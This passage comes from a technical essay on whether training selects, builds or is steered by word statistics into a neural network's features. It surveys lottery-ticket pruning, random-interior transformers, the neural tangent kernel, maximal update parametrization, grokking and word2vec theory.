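The theorem shows that a wide enough random network contains a subnetwork for *every* target of a given size. It contains one for the parity of six particular bits out of 101, and one for each of the other 1.3 billion choices of six bits. If it contains a good model of English, it also contains good models of languages that nobody has ever spoken. So the existence of a subnetwork can't explain why training arrives at a particular one. The information that singles it out has to be in the mask. Specifying which 30% of 69 million weights to keep can take about 61 million bits, and Ramanujan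 and colleagues learned their mask from the labelled photographs using gradients. Malach and colleagues also show that finding the best mask is computationally hard in general, for the same reason that training a network is.

### Transformers with random interiors

If random layers already perform useful operations, it might be enough to feed them the right inputs. Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* without removing any weights. They froze the attention and feed-forward layers at their random values and trained only the token embeddings, the position embeddings, and the unembedding. Gradient descent could therefore change only how the input was encoded and how the layers' output was read.

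The first tests covered four tasks and used two-layer models with a width of 1,024, about 25 million frozen parameters and between 90,000 and 630,000 trained ones. In modular addition, the model computes the remainder of a sum after division by 199. In the needle-in-a-haystack task, it reads up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then recalls the value paired with one marker. In decimal addition, it adds ten-digit numbers. In parenthesis balancing, it judges whether a string of up to 60 brackets closes properly. The table gives median test accuracy over ten runs, with an LSTM (an older type of sequence network) for comparison.

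| Model | Parenthesis balancing | Decimal addition | Needle in a haystack | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random interior, width 16 | 87.3% | 26.6% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| Random interior, width 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fully trained, width 16 | 100% | 67.5% | 12.0% | 97.2% |
| Fully trained, width 1,024 | 92.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fully trained LSTM, width 1,024 | 100% | 53.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

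These scores are striking for layers that were never trained. The selection view also predicts the effect of width, because wider random layers contain more computations to choose from. Some of the solutions resembled those of fully trained models. For modular addition, the embeddings arranged the numbers in circles. In the haystack task, the attention layers linked each value to its marker and then the final marker to the matching value.

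For three of the four tasks, though, the answers could not simply be read from the untrained network's activations. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding, accuracy was 92.3% on parenthesis balancing, but 27.3% on decimal addition, 17.7% on the haystack task and 0.4% on new modular additions. The models needed new input embeddings to do well on those three tasks.

Two further tasks were harder. In a memorization test with 262,144 arbitrary associations, a narrower random-interior model learned 4.5% of them, or 0.41 bits per trainable parameter, while a fully trained model learned 80.5%, or 2.88 bits per parameter. In language modeling on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the best random-interior model had a loss of 2.64 nats, compared with 1.35 for full training. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 14 and 4 equally likely tokens, respectively.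 The random-interior model had a width of 512 and about 10 million trained parameters, but a fully trained model with a width of only 32 and 0.7 million parameters did about as well. Random-interior models with four layers did worse than those with two.

The text was mostly grammatical and kept to the prompt's subject, a boy called Max and his tower of blocks, though the stories made little sense. Assigning equal probability to all 10,000 tokens would give a loss of 9.2, so embedding-only training achieved most of the reduction in loss that full training achieves. It's unclear how much of this is due to the random layers, because the residual stream runs straight from the trained embedding to the trained unembedding, and this route alone can learn which token tends to follow which.

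Zhong and Andreas attribute their results to what they call subspace selection, in which the trained embeddings confine the activations to a few directions where the random layers happen to compute something useful. In the modular addition model with random layers, ten directions held 64% of the variance after the first layer, compared with 22% in the fully trained model. In the four-layer language models, ten directions held 32% of the variance after the last layer when the layers were random and 18% when they were trained. The ten most variable neurons held only about 3% in both models with random layers, so the useful part is spread across all the neurons, unlike a lottery ticket. On the haystack task, however, the fully trained model's activations were more concentrated.

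This explanation implies a limit on what a random interior can do. To test it, Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings of random transformers to imitate other, smaller random transformers. A model of width 512 did well on targets up to about 12 dimensions wide, but the error rose sharply at 16 and 32. A language model has to keep track of far more than a dozen things at once, which would explain the poor results on stories.

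An earlier pruning experiment also shows how much depends on the embeddings. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) applied different masks to one random layer to make all the layers of a translation model. The model scored 29.45 and 17.29 on two benchmarks in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With embeddings from a trained model, the scores rose to 34.14 and 25.24, or 98% and 92% of what fully trained transformers achieved. Random layers can evidently do a lot of copying, comparing and combining. In both studies, though, the information about particular words could be stored in tables that gradient descent had trained in the ordinary way. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training develops the mechanisms they found or different ones.

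### The lazy regime

Training might also use only what is already there in the lazy regime, where the weights stay close to their starting values. The regime follows from a first-order expansion. Let $f(x, \theta)$ be the network's output for input $x$ and parameters $\theta$. Near the starting parameters $\theta_0$,

$$f(x, \theta_0 + \Delta\theta) \approx f(x, \theta_0) + \sum_i \Delta\theta_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_i}(x, \theta_0).$$

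Each slope $\partial f / \partial \theta_i$ is a function of the input, and the random starting values fix that function before training begins. If the approximation holds throughout training, the network is a linear model with these slopes as its features, and training only chooses the coefficients $\Delta\theta_i$.

Whether the approximation holds depends on the size and number of the starting weights. Take the $u \cdot v$ network again, but with 10,000 routes instead of one:

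$$f = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{j=1}^{10{,}000} u_j v_j,$$

where every weight starts at +1 or −1 at random. To raise the output by 1, it is enough to move each weight by 0.005 in the right direction, because 20,000 small contributions add up. The linear formula is then off by only about 0.00003. With more routes (and a divisor equal to the square root of their number), each weight has to move even less.

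If the single route starts from $u = v = 0.001$ with a target of 1, the linear formula gives an increase of about 500 for each weight. The actual solution is $u = v = 1$, so the initial slopes don't predict where training will end from this start.

In the lazy regime, one can say exactly how training on one input affects another. With squared loss, an error on a training input $x'$ changes the output for $x$ in proportion to

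$$K(x, x') = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_i}(x, \theta_0)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_i}(x', \theta_0).$$

Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced this quantity in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel. It measures how similar two inputs are, and in the lazy regime training does not change it. If correcting a mistake about "kitten" does little to improve predictions about "cat" at the start of training, that will still be true at the end. This is a serious handicap for a language model, and the kernel limit fails on word embeddings, as the next section shows.

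### The tangent-space proposal

In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used the lazy regime to revise the lottery metaphor. He argued that the tickets are all the functions that the linear formula can produce for some choice of $\Delta\theta$, rather than subnetworks. He calls this set the parameter tangent space. Random initialization fixes the set, and each training example then adds one linear equation that $\Delta\theta$ must satisfy. A network with more parameters than examples has many exact solutions, and on his account gradient descent in effect picks one of them at random, though reaching it still takes many steps. Wentworth wrote that he wouldn't bet on the idea against someone likely to know the subject.

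The idea that many parameter settings fit the training data exactly suits image classifiers better than current language models. Meta trained Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, so there are far more predictions to fit than parameters to adjust.

A commenter suggested testing this view by finding the best function in a random network's tangent space directly and comparing it with the result of normal training. For squared loss, this only requires solving one large system of linear equations. Someone replied that researchers had already done this for infinitely wide networks, and that the kernel models did worse than real networks "but not by a lot". They added that most of the problems tested were fairly easy, and that kernel models can't explain feature learning because the function each neuron computes never changes.

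That last point matters more for the origin of features than the small gap in accuracy does. If training were fully lazy, a trained language model would have the same hidden features it had at the start. The proposal may still describe some fine-tuning quite well, since a pretrained model already has useful features.

#### Does an untrained network contain a dog recognizer?

Most of the discussion under the post was about Wentworth's side remark that he doubted a random network contains a subcircuit that recognizes dogs. When commenters asked why, he explained that he meant a neuron that reliably responds to dogs. There are so many possible functions of an image that no network could have neurons for more than a tiny fraction of them. But something as simple as an edge detector could well appear by chance.

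Commenters replied by citing the pruning results, which show that random networks contain subnetworks that classify images and that the extra size required is modest. Wentworth answered that the neurons in those subnetworks don't respond to dogs before pruning, because they also receive input from the rest of the network. Pruning removes that input and so changes what they compute. If no neuron correlates with dogs at the start, nothing in particular would lead gradient descent to strengthen the neurons in these subnetworks over others.

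A commenter in the same thread imagined a network in which several connections join each pair of units, with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. You can give any pair any whole-number weight up to some limit by choosing which connections to keep, and so build almost any circuit. It seems wrong to say that this network already contained a dog recognizer. Another commenter compared such claims to the sculptor's line that the statue was already in the stone.

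The selection side had a good reply, though, which was that the dog detector need not be a single neuron. If some weighted sum of neurons responds to dogs, gradient descent can find it easily. Such a sum is a direction in activation space, so it is a feature by the usual definition. Wentworth agreed that the right standard might lie between a single neuron and a pruned subnetwork, and he proposed the tangent space. On that standard, the network needs a parameter for which the effect of a small change on the output tracks whether the image contains a dog.

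### Three senses of "already there"

Much of this disagreement comes from using one phrase for three different claims. A dog recognizer may be *present as a feature*, meaning that some direction in the untrained network's activations already correlates with the presence of dogs in the input. It may be *reachable by pruning*, meaning that removing some weights would produce one. Or it may be *reachable by a small change*, meaning that slightly adjusting the starting parameters would produce one.

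The first two claims provably differ. Pruning whole neurons from a two-layer network doesn't change what the remaining neurons compute. Malach and colleagues show that this kind of pruning is no more powerful than fitting new output weights to random features. A model built that way can't imitate a single ReLU neuron with chosen weights unless the number of random features or the size of the output weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Pruning individual weights can imitate that neuron easily. So pruning can produce a function even when no feature in the random network resembles it.

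Recent work on language models has tested all three. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extends the pruning proofs to attention. The match between a query and a key depends only on the product of two weight matrices, so two random matrices can serve as the two random layers in Malach's construction. The result covers whole transformers, but only those without normalization layers, which real language models have. Otsuka and colleagues also ran edge-popup on random GPT-2 models of up to medium size, using text from Wikipedia. The loss of the selected subnetworks approached that of trained models, especially when the random query and key weights were about 2.8 times their usual size. This is good evidence that pruning a random network can produce a working language model, although, as with images, edge-popup used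 gradients from the training data to select the mask.

For small changes, the evidence is strong only in models that have already been trained. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In larger models, a larger share of the noisy copies did better than the original on tasks such as mathematics. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, selecting the best 50 copies and combining their answers by vote worked about as well as standard reinforcement learning, though some of the gain came from better answer formatting.

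*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a more modest result. Researchers made 300 noisy copies of each of 18 models and kept the 20 copies of each model that did best on school mathematics problems. For 12 of the 18 models, some of the selected copies still beat the original on new problems, but on average only 20% of the selected copies did.

Untrained networks behave very differently. Gan and Isola compare finding a good solution near random starting weights to looking for a needle in a haystack. In their small network, which predicts the next point on a curve, small random changes to the untrained weights barely changed the predictions. This doesn't refute Wentworth, because random noise is a poor way to explore a tangent space. In the network with 10,000 routes, moving every weight by 0.005 in the right direction changes the output by 1, while moving each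 by the same amount in a random direction typically changes it by about 0.007. A gradient could therefore find a nearby solution that thousands of random guesses would miss.

That leaves presence as a feature, which the selection view needs if training only amplifies what is already there, but the evidence for it is the weakest. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the readout, the model scored well only on parenthesis balancing. The sparse autoencoders that Heap and colleagues fitted to randomized Pythia models mostly found features for one token or a handful. Random layers mix and pass on information about which tokens are in the text, so directions for single tokens are expected from the start. None of these experiments found a direction in an untrained model that tracks what a text says across different wordings. Random parameters don't encode the similarity in meaning between "shut for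 good" and "went out of business", and neither pruning nor a small change can add it without information from the text.

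## The view that training builds features that were not there

If no direction in an untrained model tracks what a text says, training has to create one. On the building view, gradient descent does this by changing what the hidden units respond to until the model has features unlike anything in the random network. This kind of training belongs to the feature-learning, or rich, regime, which is the opposite of the lazy regime.

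In a wide network, tiny coordinated changes to many weights can add up, so gradient descent may be able to build new features even though its steps are small and local.

### How a 1% change can remake a unit

A hidden unit in a network of width 10,000 receives 10,000 activations through random weights of about 0.01. If we simplify each activation to +1 or −1, most of the terms cancel because their signs are random, and the unit's total input is typically about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1.

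Suppose one gradient step changes each of 10,000 weights by 0.0001, which is 1% of its size. Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the activation entering it, so on the text that caused the update, all the changes push the total the same way and shift it by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. That is as much as the random weights contribute together. If the changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, as the random weights do, and the total would shift by only about 0.01.

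The step also affects other texts. If the first text produced activations $x_i$ and another produces $x'_i$, the total for the other text shifts by

$$\Delta z(x') = 0.0001 \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} x_i\, x'_i.$$

The shift is 0.2 when the two sets of activations agree in 60% of places, and typically about 0.01 when they are unrelated. So the unit now responds more strongly to whatever resembles the first text. Over many steps, what texts about kittens have in common can add up, while the accidental parts mostly cancel.

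The same holds for a whole layer of 10,000 such units. The square root of the sum of squared entries is 100 for the layer's random weights and 1 for the change. Yet the random matrix stretches any vector by a factor of at most about 2, and the change stretches the first text's activations by a factor of 1. How far the weights move is therefore a poor guide to whether features have changed.

### Yang and Hu's theorem

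Whether training makes changes of this kind depends on how the network's designer scales the starting weights, the outputs and the learning rate with width. The network of 10,000 routes from the discussion of the lazy regime shows how much the scaling matters. With a divisor of 100, each weight had to move by only 0.005 to raise the output by 1. Now use a divisor of 10,000:

$$f = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \sum_{j=1}^{10{,}000} u_j v_j.$$

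Every weight again starts at +1 or −1, so about half of the products are +1, half are −1, and the output is close to zero. If gradient descent with tiny steps raises the output to 1, the positive products grow to 2.41 and the negative ones shrink to −0.41. The weights in the positive products grow in size from 1 to 1.55, and those in the negative products shrink from 1 to 0.64. The hidden units change substantially, although only the divisor differs from the previous example.

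Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied fully connected networks of any depth in the limit of infinite width. They compared scaling schemes, which set how the multiplier on each layer's weights, the size of the random starting values, and the learning rate change with width. They call a scheme stable if activations and outputs don't blow up as the network gets wider, and nontrivial if the outputs change during training. They proved that, in the limit, every stable and nontrivial scheme either learns features or trains the network as a kernel method, in which the features stay as they were at the random start.

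Every stable and nontrivial scheme then has one of two limits. Either the activations in the last hidden layer change by an amount that doesn't vanish as the width grows, or the output follows a fixed kernel $K$, as in the lazy regime:

$$f_{t+1}(x) = f_t(x) - \eta\, K(x, x_t)\, e_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the training input at step $t$ and $e_t$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for that input. No scheme has both properties.

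How much training changes a network's features depends on an exponent $r$. The last hidden layer's activations change by roughly $n^{-r}$, where $n$ is the width. Training is unstable if $r$ is negative. The features change if $r$ is zero, but for any positive $r$ the changes vanish as the width grows and the kernel stays fixed. The usual kernel scheme has $r = 1/2$, so at a width of 10,000 each activation changes by about 0.01.

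Yang and Hu assumed that the non-linear function is tanh or a smoothed version of ReLU, that training uses plain gradient descent on small batches, and that the number of training steps doesn't grow with the width. Their result can fail without the non-linearity. They give the counterexample of a linear network with one hidden layer that learns features and also follows a fixed kernel when only the first layer trains.

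In the theorem, "feature learning" also means only that the activations change for some training data. The new features may not track anything interesting. The theorem gives stronger evidence against kernel limits as a description of language models. In a kernel limit, pretraining doesn't help at all with a new task for which the network gets a new output layer, even if fine-tuning then adjusts every layer. Pretrained language models do help with new tasks, so a kernel limit can't be a good description of them.

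The standard way of initializing networks also has a kernel limit. As the width $n$ grows, the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to $1/n$ to keep the outputs from growing without bound, and in the limit the features don't change during training. Yang and Hu stress that this doesn't contradict the feature learning seen in ordinary networks, which have a finite width. Their alternative, the maximal update parametrization, divides the outputs by a further $\sqrt{n}$ and rescales the first layer, so that every layer changes as much as stability allows.

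### Word embeddings in the two limits

Yang and Hu tested the difference on word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word embeddings. Their version is a network with one hidden layer and no non-linearity. It averages the embeddings of the words around a gap and learns to distinguish the missing word from randomly chosen ones. They used two training texts, the first 100 million characters of a 2006 copy of Wikipedia, with 71,291 different words, and a longer extract with 142,276.

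The test consists of analogy questions, such as "Which word is to 'queen' as 'man' is to 'woman'?" The model computes $h(\text{man}) - h(\text{woman}) + h(\text{queen})$, where $h$ is a word's embedding, and answers with the word whose embedding has the largest inner product with the result. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Network | Shorter text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
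| Infinite width, kernel limit | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Width 256, feature learning | 41.58% | 54.24% |
| Width 1,024, feature learning | 42.56% | 55.69% |
| Infinite width, feature learning | 43.31% | 56.45% |

The zeros follow from the theory, because in the kernel limit the embeddings keep their random starting values. Each answer is therefore a random draw from the vocabulary, with a one in 71,288 chance of being correct on the shorter text. Yang and Hu also plotted the embeddings of large US cities and of states in two dimensions. The two groups are randomly mixed in the kernel limit but separate in the feature-learning networks, more clearly at greater width.

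This comparison uses the same text and architecture and changes only the scaling. The result rules out a purely lazy account of word embeddings. Yang and Hu's theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, since the network is linear, but they calculated both limits for it separately.

The test shows less about a transformer's inner layers, because the random-interior transformers of Zhong and Andreas also had trained embeddings. The whole result is consistent with the view that training selects computations from random layers. We need a different example to show gradient descent changing the layer that does the computing.

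### What one giant step can learn

*How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2024) studies how first-layer weights turn towards the few input directions that the target $y$ depends on. Each input $z$ is a list of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers. With $d = 1{,}000$, the weights of a randomly initialized hidden unit have a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 with any given direction.

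If the network's output starts at zero, one gradient step adds to the unit's weights $w$ a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{\nu=1}^{n} y_\nu\, \varphi'(w \cdot z_\nu)\, z_\nu,$$

where $n$ is now the number of examples in the batch. Suppose the target is just the first input, $y = z_1$, and ignore the factor $\varphi'$ for a moment. The sum then has a component of about 1 along the first direction, plus random noise of length $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 10,000 examples the noise is about 0.32. If the learning rate is large enough for the new term to swamp the starting weights, the unit's cosine similarity with the right direction goes from 0.03 to about 0.95 in one step. With 100 examples it would reach only about 0.3.

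Dandi and colleagues prove the general pattern. With a batch size proportional to $d$, one step can align the first layer with the target along only one direction. Learning several directions in one step takes about $d^2$ examples. Some directions are harder still, because they don't appear in the target's simpler correlations with the input. If a direction first appears in a correlation with a polynomial of degree $\ell$, learning it in one step takes about $d^{\ell}$ examples. A product of six inputs, the counterpart of the parity problem for these data, has $\ell = 6$.

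Parts of this were already known. Ba and colleagues had shown in 2022 that one such gradient step changes the weight matrix by approximately rank one and can beat kernel methods. Damian and colleagues had shown that slightly more than $d^2$ examples are enough to learn several directions. Dandi and colleagues added that smaller batches are not enough to do this.

Several steps can find directions that one step misses, even with batches proportional to $d$. If the target is $z_1 + z_1 z_2$, the first step finds only the first direction, because the product $z_1 z_2$ isn't correlated with any single input. After that step, the factor $\varphi'$ depends on $z_1$. For a ReLU unit it is 1 when $z_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so the next sum includes only examples with positive $z_1$. Among these, the target rises with $z_2$, so the second step finds the second direction. If the target is $z_1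 + z_2 z_3$, knowing the first direction doesn't help, and no fixed number of such steps finds the other two.

Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, the first version of this work, give two targets that differ in one sign. With either target, the network first learns the direction of $z_1 + z_2$. If the target is $z_1 + z_2 + z_1^2 - z_2^2$, the last two terms equal $(z_1 + z_2)(z_1 - z_2)$, so learning the first direction lets the network find the direction of $z_1 - z_2$. If the target is $z_1 + z_2 + z_1^2 + z_2^2$, learning the first direction doesn't let the network find the second.

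This supports the building view better than the embedding test does. A hidden unit comes to track a feature it had almost no relation to at the start, and learning that feature makes another one learnable. But these networks have only two layers, and their output weights stay fixed while the first layer learns. The inputs are also very unlike text, because all the structure is in the targets. Dandi and colleagues argue that their setting is relevant to language models, which are also trained on large batches, often in a single pass over the data. These similarities are real, but language models take a great many small steps rather than a few giant ones.

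### Learning in stages

With small steps, features can also appear one after another. The long flat stretch in the $u \cdot v$ network's loss came from starting near the point where both weights are zero. That point is a saddle, where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) describes training as a path that passes close to a series of saddles, with a flat stretch near each.

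The first result explains where the saddles come from. Suppose a narrow network has trained until the gradient of its loss is zero. A wider network can copy it exactly, for example by adding a unit with zero weights, or by splitting one unit into two identical ones that divide its outgoing weight between them. The wider network's gradient is then also zero, even though the extra unit could lower the loss if its weights changed. The second result is that the wider network can keep behaving like the narrow one as long as nothing makes the identical units differ.

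These two results apply to one layer of a deeper network. That layer can be a standard attention layer, in which case the units are attention heads. To analyze the path that training takes, Zhang and colleagues had to use simpler two-layer networks and infinitely small steps, and they call part of the argument heuristic.

In linear networks that start with small weights, the data separate the stages. Let $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ be the strengths of the patterns in the correlation between inputs and targets, from strongest to weakest. The weights grow along the $k$-th pattern like $e^{s_k t}$. If they start at size $\epsilon$, then by the time the strongest pattern has reached a size of about 1, the next has reached only about

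$$\epsilon^{\,1 - s_2/s_1}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a second pattern half as strong as the first, this is about 0.03. All the hidden units, which started in random directions, have lined up with the strongest pattern, and the network behaves as if it had a single unit. The second pattern then grows. If the second pattern is 90% as strong as the first, it has already reached about 0.5, and the two are not cleanly separated.

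In quadratic networks, and in attention layers without the softmax, the random starting values separate the stages instead. A simple model of one unit's growth is $du/dt = u^2$, in which larger units grow disproportionately fast. If one unit starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the second is still below 0.02 when the first reaches 1. The unit or head with the most favourable starting values learns first, while the others stay near zero. A transformer's attention is closer to this case than to the linear one, though it differs from what Zhang and colleagues analysed in its softmax, its many layers and its usual starting values. They also note that the same architectures can learn smoothly, without flat stretches, from different starting values.

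#### From random features to learned ones

Grokking follows a different sequence, in which a network first fits its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) divides grokking in networks with one hidden layer into three stages.

In the first stage, training is lazy, meaning that the hidden layer hardly changes while the output layer learns to fit the training examples using the hidden layer's random features. Once the fit is good, little error is left to send back to the hidden layer. But weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights slightly, prevents a perfect fit, and the remaining error signal carries information about the correct answers.

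In the second stage, this signal trains each hidden unit separately. Tian proves that each unit's weights $w$ climb the function

$$\mathcal{E}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\tilde{Y}^{\top} \varphi(Xw)\|^2,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $\tilde{Y}$ holds the correct answers with their averages subtracted. The function is large when the unit's activation correlates strongly with the answers, and its peaks are the features that units can learn.

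For addition modulo an odd number, Tian worked out all the peaks. At each one, the unit's weights follow a single wave around the circle of numbers, with 35 possible frequencies when the modulus is 71. This fits the circles that Zhong and Andreas found in the embeddings of their addition models. In the third stage, the units begin to interact. The error signal shifts towards features that are still missing, and units with similar activations move apart.

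In Tian's experiments on addition modulo 71, a network with 2,048 hidden units, trained on 40% of the possible sums, grokked with a small amount of weight decay but failed to grok without it. The theory also reproduces the lazy regime, because the late error signal vanishes as the network's width goes to infinity.

This account gives some support to both views. The random features are needed at the start, because without them the hidden layer would get no good signal. The peaks are separate, so a unit's starting weights presumably determine which one it climbs. But the task determines where the peaks are, and the same random weights trained on a different operation would end up with different features. Tian's complete list of peaks requires a squared activation function or a close relative, and a task with exact mathematical symmetry, whereas natural language has no set of features as tidy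 as those 35 frequencies.

### How a concept gets a consistent direction

Neither account explains why a concept has the same direction in different contexts. If the step from "king" to "queen" pointed one way in activation space and the step from "man" to "woman" pointed another, there would be no single feature for gender. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (July 2026) track the alignment between such directions exactly throughout training.

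The model is a linear network with one hidden layer, and the data have two concepts with two values each, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). The score $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity between the direction from circle to square among red objects and the same direction among blue ones. If $\alpha = 1$, shape has the same direction for both colours, so a probe trained to detect shape in red objects can use that direction for blue ones.

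Any lack of alignment comes from information about particular combinations, such as something true only of red squares and blue circles. Let $\nu_x$ be the strength of such information in the inputs relative to the strength of shape itself, and $\nu_y$ the same ratio in the targets. Training then ends at

$$\alpha_{\infty} = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}.$$

For example, when $\nu_x = 0.25$ and $\nu_y = 0.04$, the alignment is 0.6 in the raw inputs and 0.92 in the targets, and it ends at 0.82 in the hidden layer.

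The formula doesn't include the starting weights, so the data alone determine the final alignment as long as those weights contain even a faint trace of the concept. The starting weights do affect how the alignment reaches that final value. When they are small and the data favour shape over the combinations, the alignment climbs close to 1, stays there for a long time and then falls to its final value. Training might well stop before it falls. When the starting weights are large, the alignment never rises above its final value.

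Yang and colleagues show that the final alignment in deeper linear networks improves with depth if the targets are better aligned than the inputs. They also prove that two common types of non-linear function never strengthen the alignment in very wide two-layer networks and usually weaken it.

They checked several predictions on small image networks. Over 20 random seeds, larger starting weights lowered the peak alignment, and extra layers raised the final alignment. They also tested Google's language model Gemma 4 E2B on 18 pairs of languages, using 80 word pairs, such as "man" and "hombre", for each. Switching off the non-linear function in the last feed-forward part made the translation direction more consistent for all 18, and linear probes improved by about one percentage point on average. This supports the result about non-linear functions but doesn't test the account of training, because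 Gemma was already trained.

The exact solution makes the strong assumptions that the data are symmetric in shape and colour and that the output layer is always optimal for the current hidden layer. A linear network can also only recombine its inputs, so shape has to be readable from the inputs from the start. The theory explains how a direction becomes consistent, but not how training could create a feature that no linear probe could have read from the input. A model has to combine words non-linearly to recognize that "shut for good" and "went out of business" describe the same event.

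### Is a nearby network a selected one?

A defender of the selection view can answer that all of this is still selection. In the width example, the changed unit's weights are within 1% of their starting values. On this view, the new network was already one of the random network's neighbours, and gradient descent only selected it.

That is true, but it explains very little, because the unit has so many neighbours. Moving each of its 10,000 weights up or down by 0.0001 gives $2^{10{,}000}$ neighbours, or about $10^{3{,}010}$. For any pattern of +1s and −1s, one of them responds more strongly than the original unit by 1. The proof by Malach and colleagues had the same weakness.

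The reply is also incompatible with Wentworth's version of selection, in which the slopes at the start determine which functions are available. Suppose the unit applies tanh and its total input rises from 0.5 to 1.5. A linear formula using the starting slope gives a rise of 0.79 in the unit's activation, but the actual rise is only 0.44. The network is close to its starting point in parameter space but well outside the range where the linear formula is accurate.

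The selection view better explains which part of a network learns what. In the quadratic networks, a small initial advantage determines which unit learns first, and something similar may happen among a transformer's attention heads. Even in a linear network, a direction needs a nonzero starting component to grow. But random weights contain a small component of every direction, useful or not. In these theories, the correlations between inputs and targets determine which components grow, and for a language model those correlations come from text.

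## The view that word statistics decide which features form

The simplest correlations in a language model's training text are counts of which words appear near each other. The third view of where features come from is that statistics like these determine which features form and in what order, almost regardless of the model's random starting parameters. The best evidence comes from word2vec, the word-embedding method whose kernel limit learned nothing. Using little more than word counts, researchers can calculate how a close approximation of word2vec develops semantic features from random parameters, from start to finish.

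### Broad categories before fine ones

The idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings is older than neural language models. The linguist Zellig Harris gave it its classic form in 1954, and it is now called the distributional hypothesis. "Cat" and "dog" both appear near "vet", "fed" and "fur", so they would have similar entries in a table of neighbouring words. Whether such a table could amount to meaning is a separate question.

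Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, showed how gradient descent can extract categories from a table of items and their properties. Their network takes an item such as canary, salmon, oak or rose and predicts its properties, such as whether it can move, can fly or has petals. It has two layers of weights and no non-linearity. Singular value decomposition splits the table into patterns, each with a strength $s$. One pattern contrasts animals with plants, and weaker ones contrast canary with salmon and oak with rose.

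If the network starts with each pattern at a small size $\epsilon$, it has learned a pattern almost completely by about

$$t = \frac{c}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon},$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the learning rate. Strong patterns therefore come first, and the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. Children also tend to learn broad categories first.

The order depends on having two layers. A network with one layer of weights can compute the same functions, but it learns every pattern at the same pace and has learned 63% of each by time $c$. With two layers, each layer's growth depends on the other's, as in the $u \cdot v$ example, so a pattern's early lead over the others grows.

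When the network has learned only the contrast between animals and plants, it makes the same predictions for salmon as for canary, so its output for whether a salmon can fly is about halfway between yes and no. Saxe and colleagues connect such stages with the false beliefs that children sometimes hold temporarily.

But the researchers gave this network the list of properties. A model trained on ordinary text has no such list, so it has to use the neighbouring words.

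### What word2vec approximates

The usual version of word2vec trains on real pairs of words, found close together in the text, and on random pairs. The model estimates the probability that a pair is real as $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the inner product of the two words' vectors. Gradient descent changes the vectors to make these probabilities more accurate.

In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which inner products are best. Let $P_{ij}$ be the fraction of real pairs that consist of words $i$ and $j$, and let $P_iP_j$ be the fraction expected by chance from how common the two words are. With $k$ random pairs for every real one, this pair contributes

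$$-P_{ij}\ln\sigma(x) \;-\; k\,P_iP_j\ln\sigma(-x)$$

to the loss. The slope is zero at

$$x = \ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} - \ln k.$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is 0 for words that appear together as often as expected by chance, and 0.69 for words that appear together twice that often. Word2vec therefore compresses a table of co-occurrence statistics, although it never builds the table.

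A perfect copy of the table would generally need vectors about as long as the vocabulary. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary from Wikipedia had 189,533 words, while word vectors usually have a few hundred entries. Vectors that short lose most of the table, and we can't tell from the formula which parts they keep. Levy and Goldberg compressed a similar table directly, with the negative entries set to zero. The resulting vectors did at least as well as word2vec's on word similarity but worse on analogies. Levy and Goldberg suspected that word2vec did better on analogies because it gives more weight to frequent pairs.

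### An approximation that can be solved

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found out which parts survive by simplifying the loss before solving it. For small $x$, the loss on a real pair, $\ln(1+e^{-x})$, is approximately $\ln 2 - x/2 + x^2/8$. The loss on a random pair is the same with $+x/2$. If we drop the constant and double the rest, the pair $(i,j)$ contributes

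$$\Psi^+_{ij}P_{ij}\Big(\frac{x^2}{4} - x\Big) + \Psi^-_{ij}P_iP_j\Big(\frac{x^2}{4} + x\Big), \qquad x = w_i \cdot w_j.$$

The factors $\Psi^+$ and $\Psi^-$ stand for word2vec's practical adjustments, such as skipping many occurrences of very common words.

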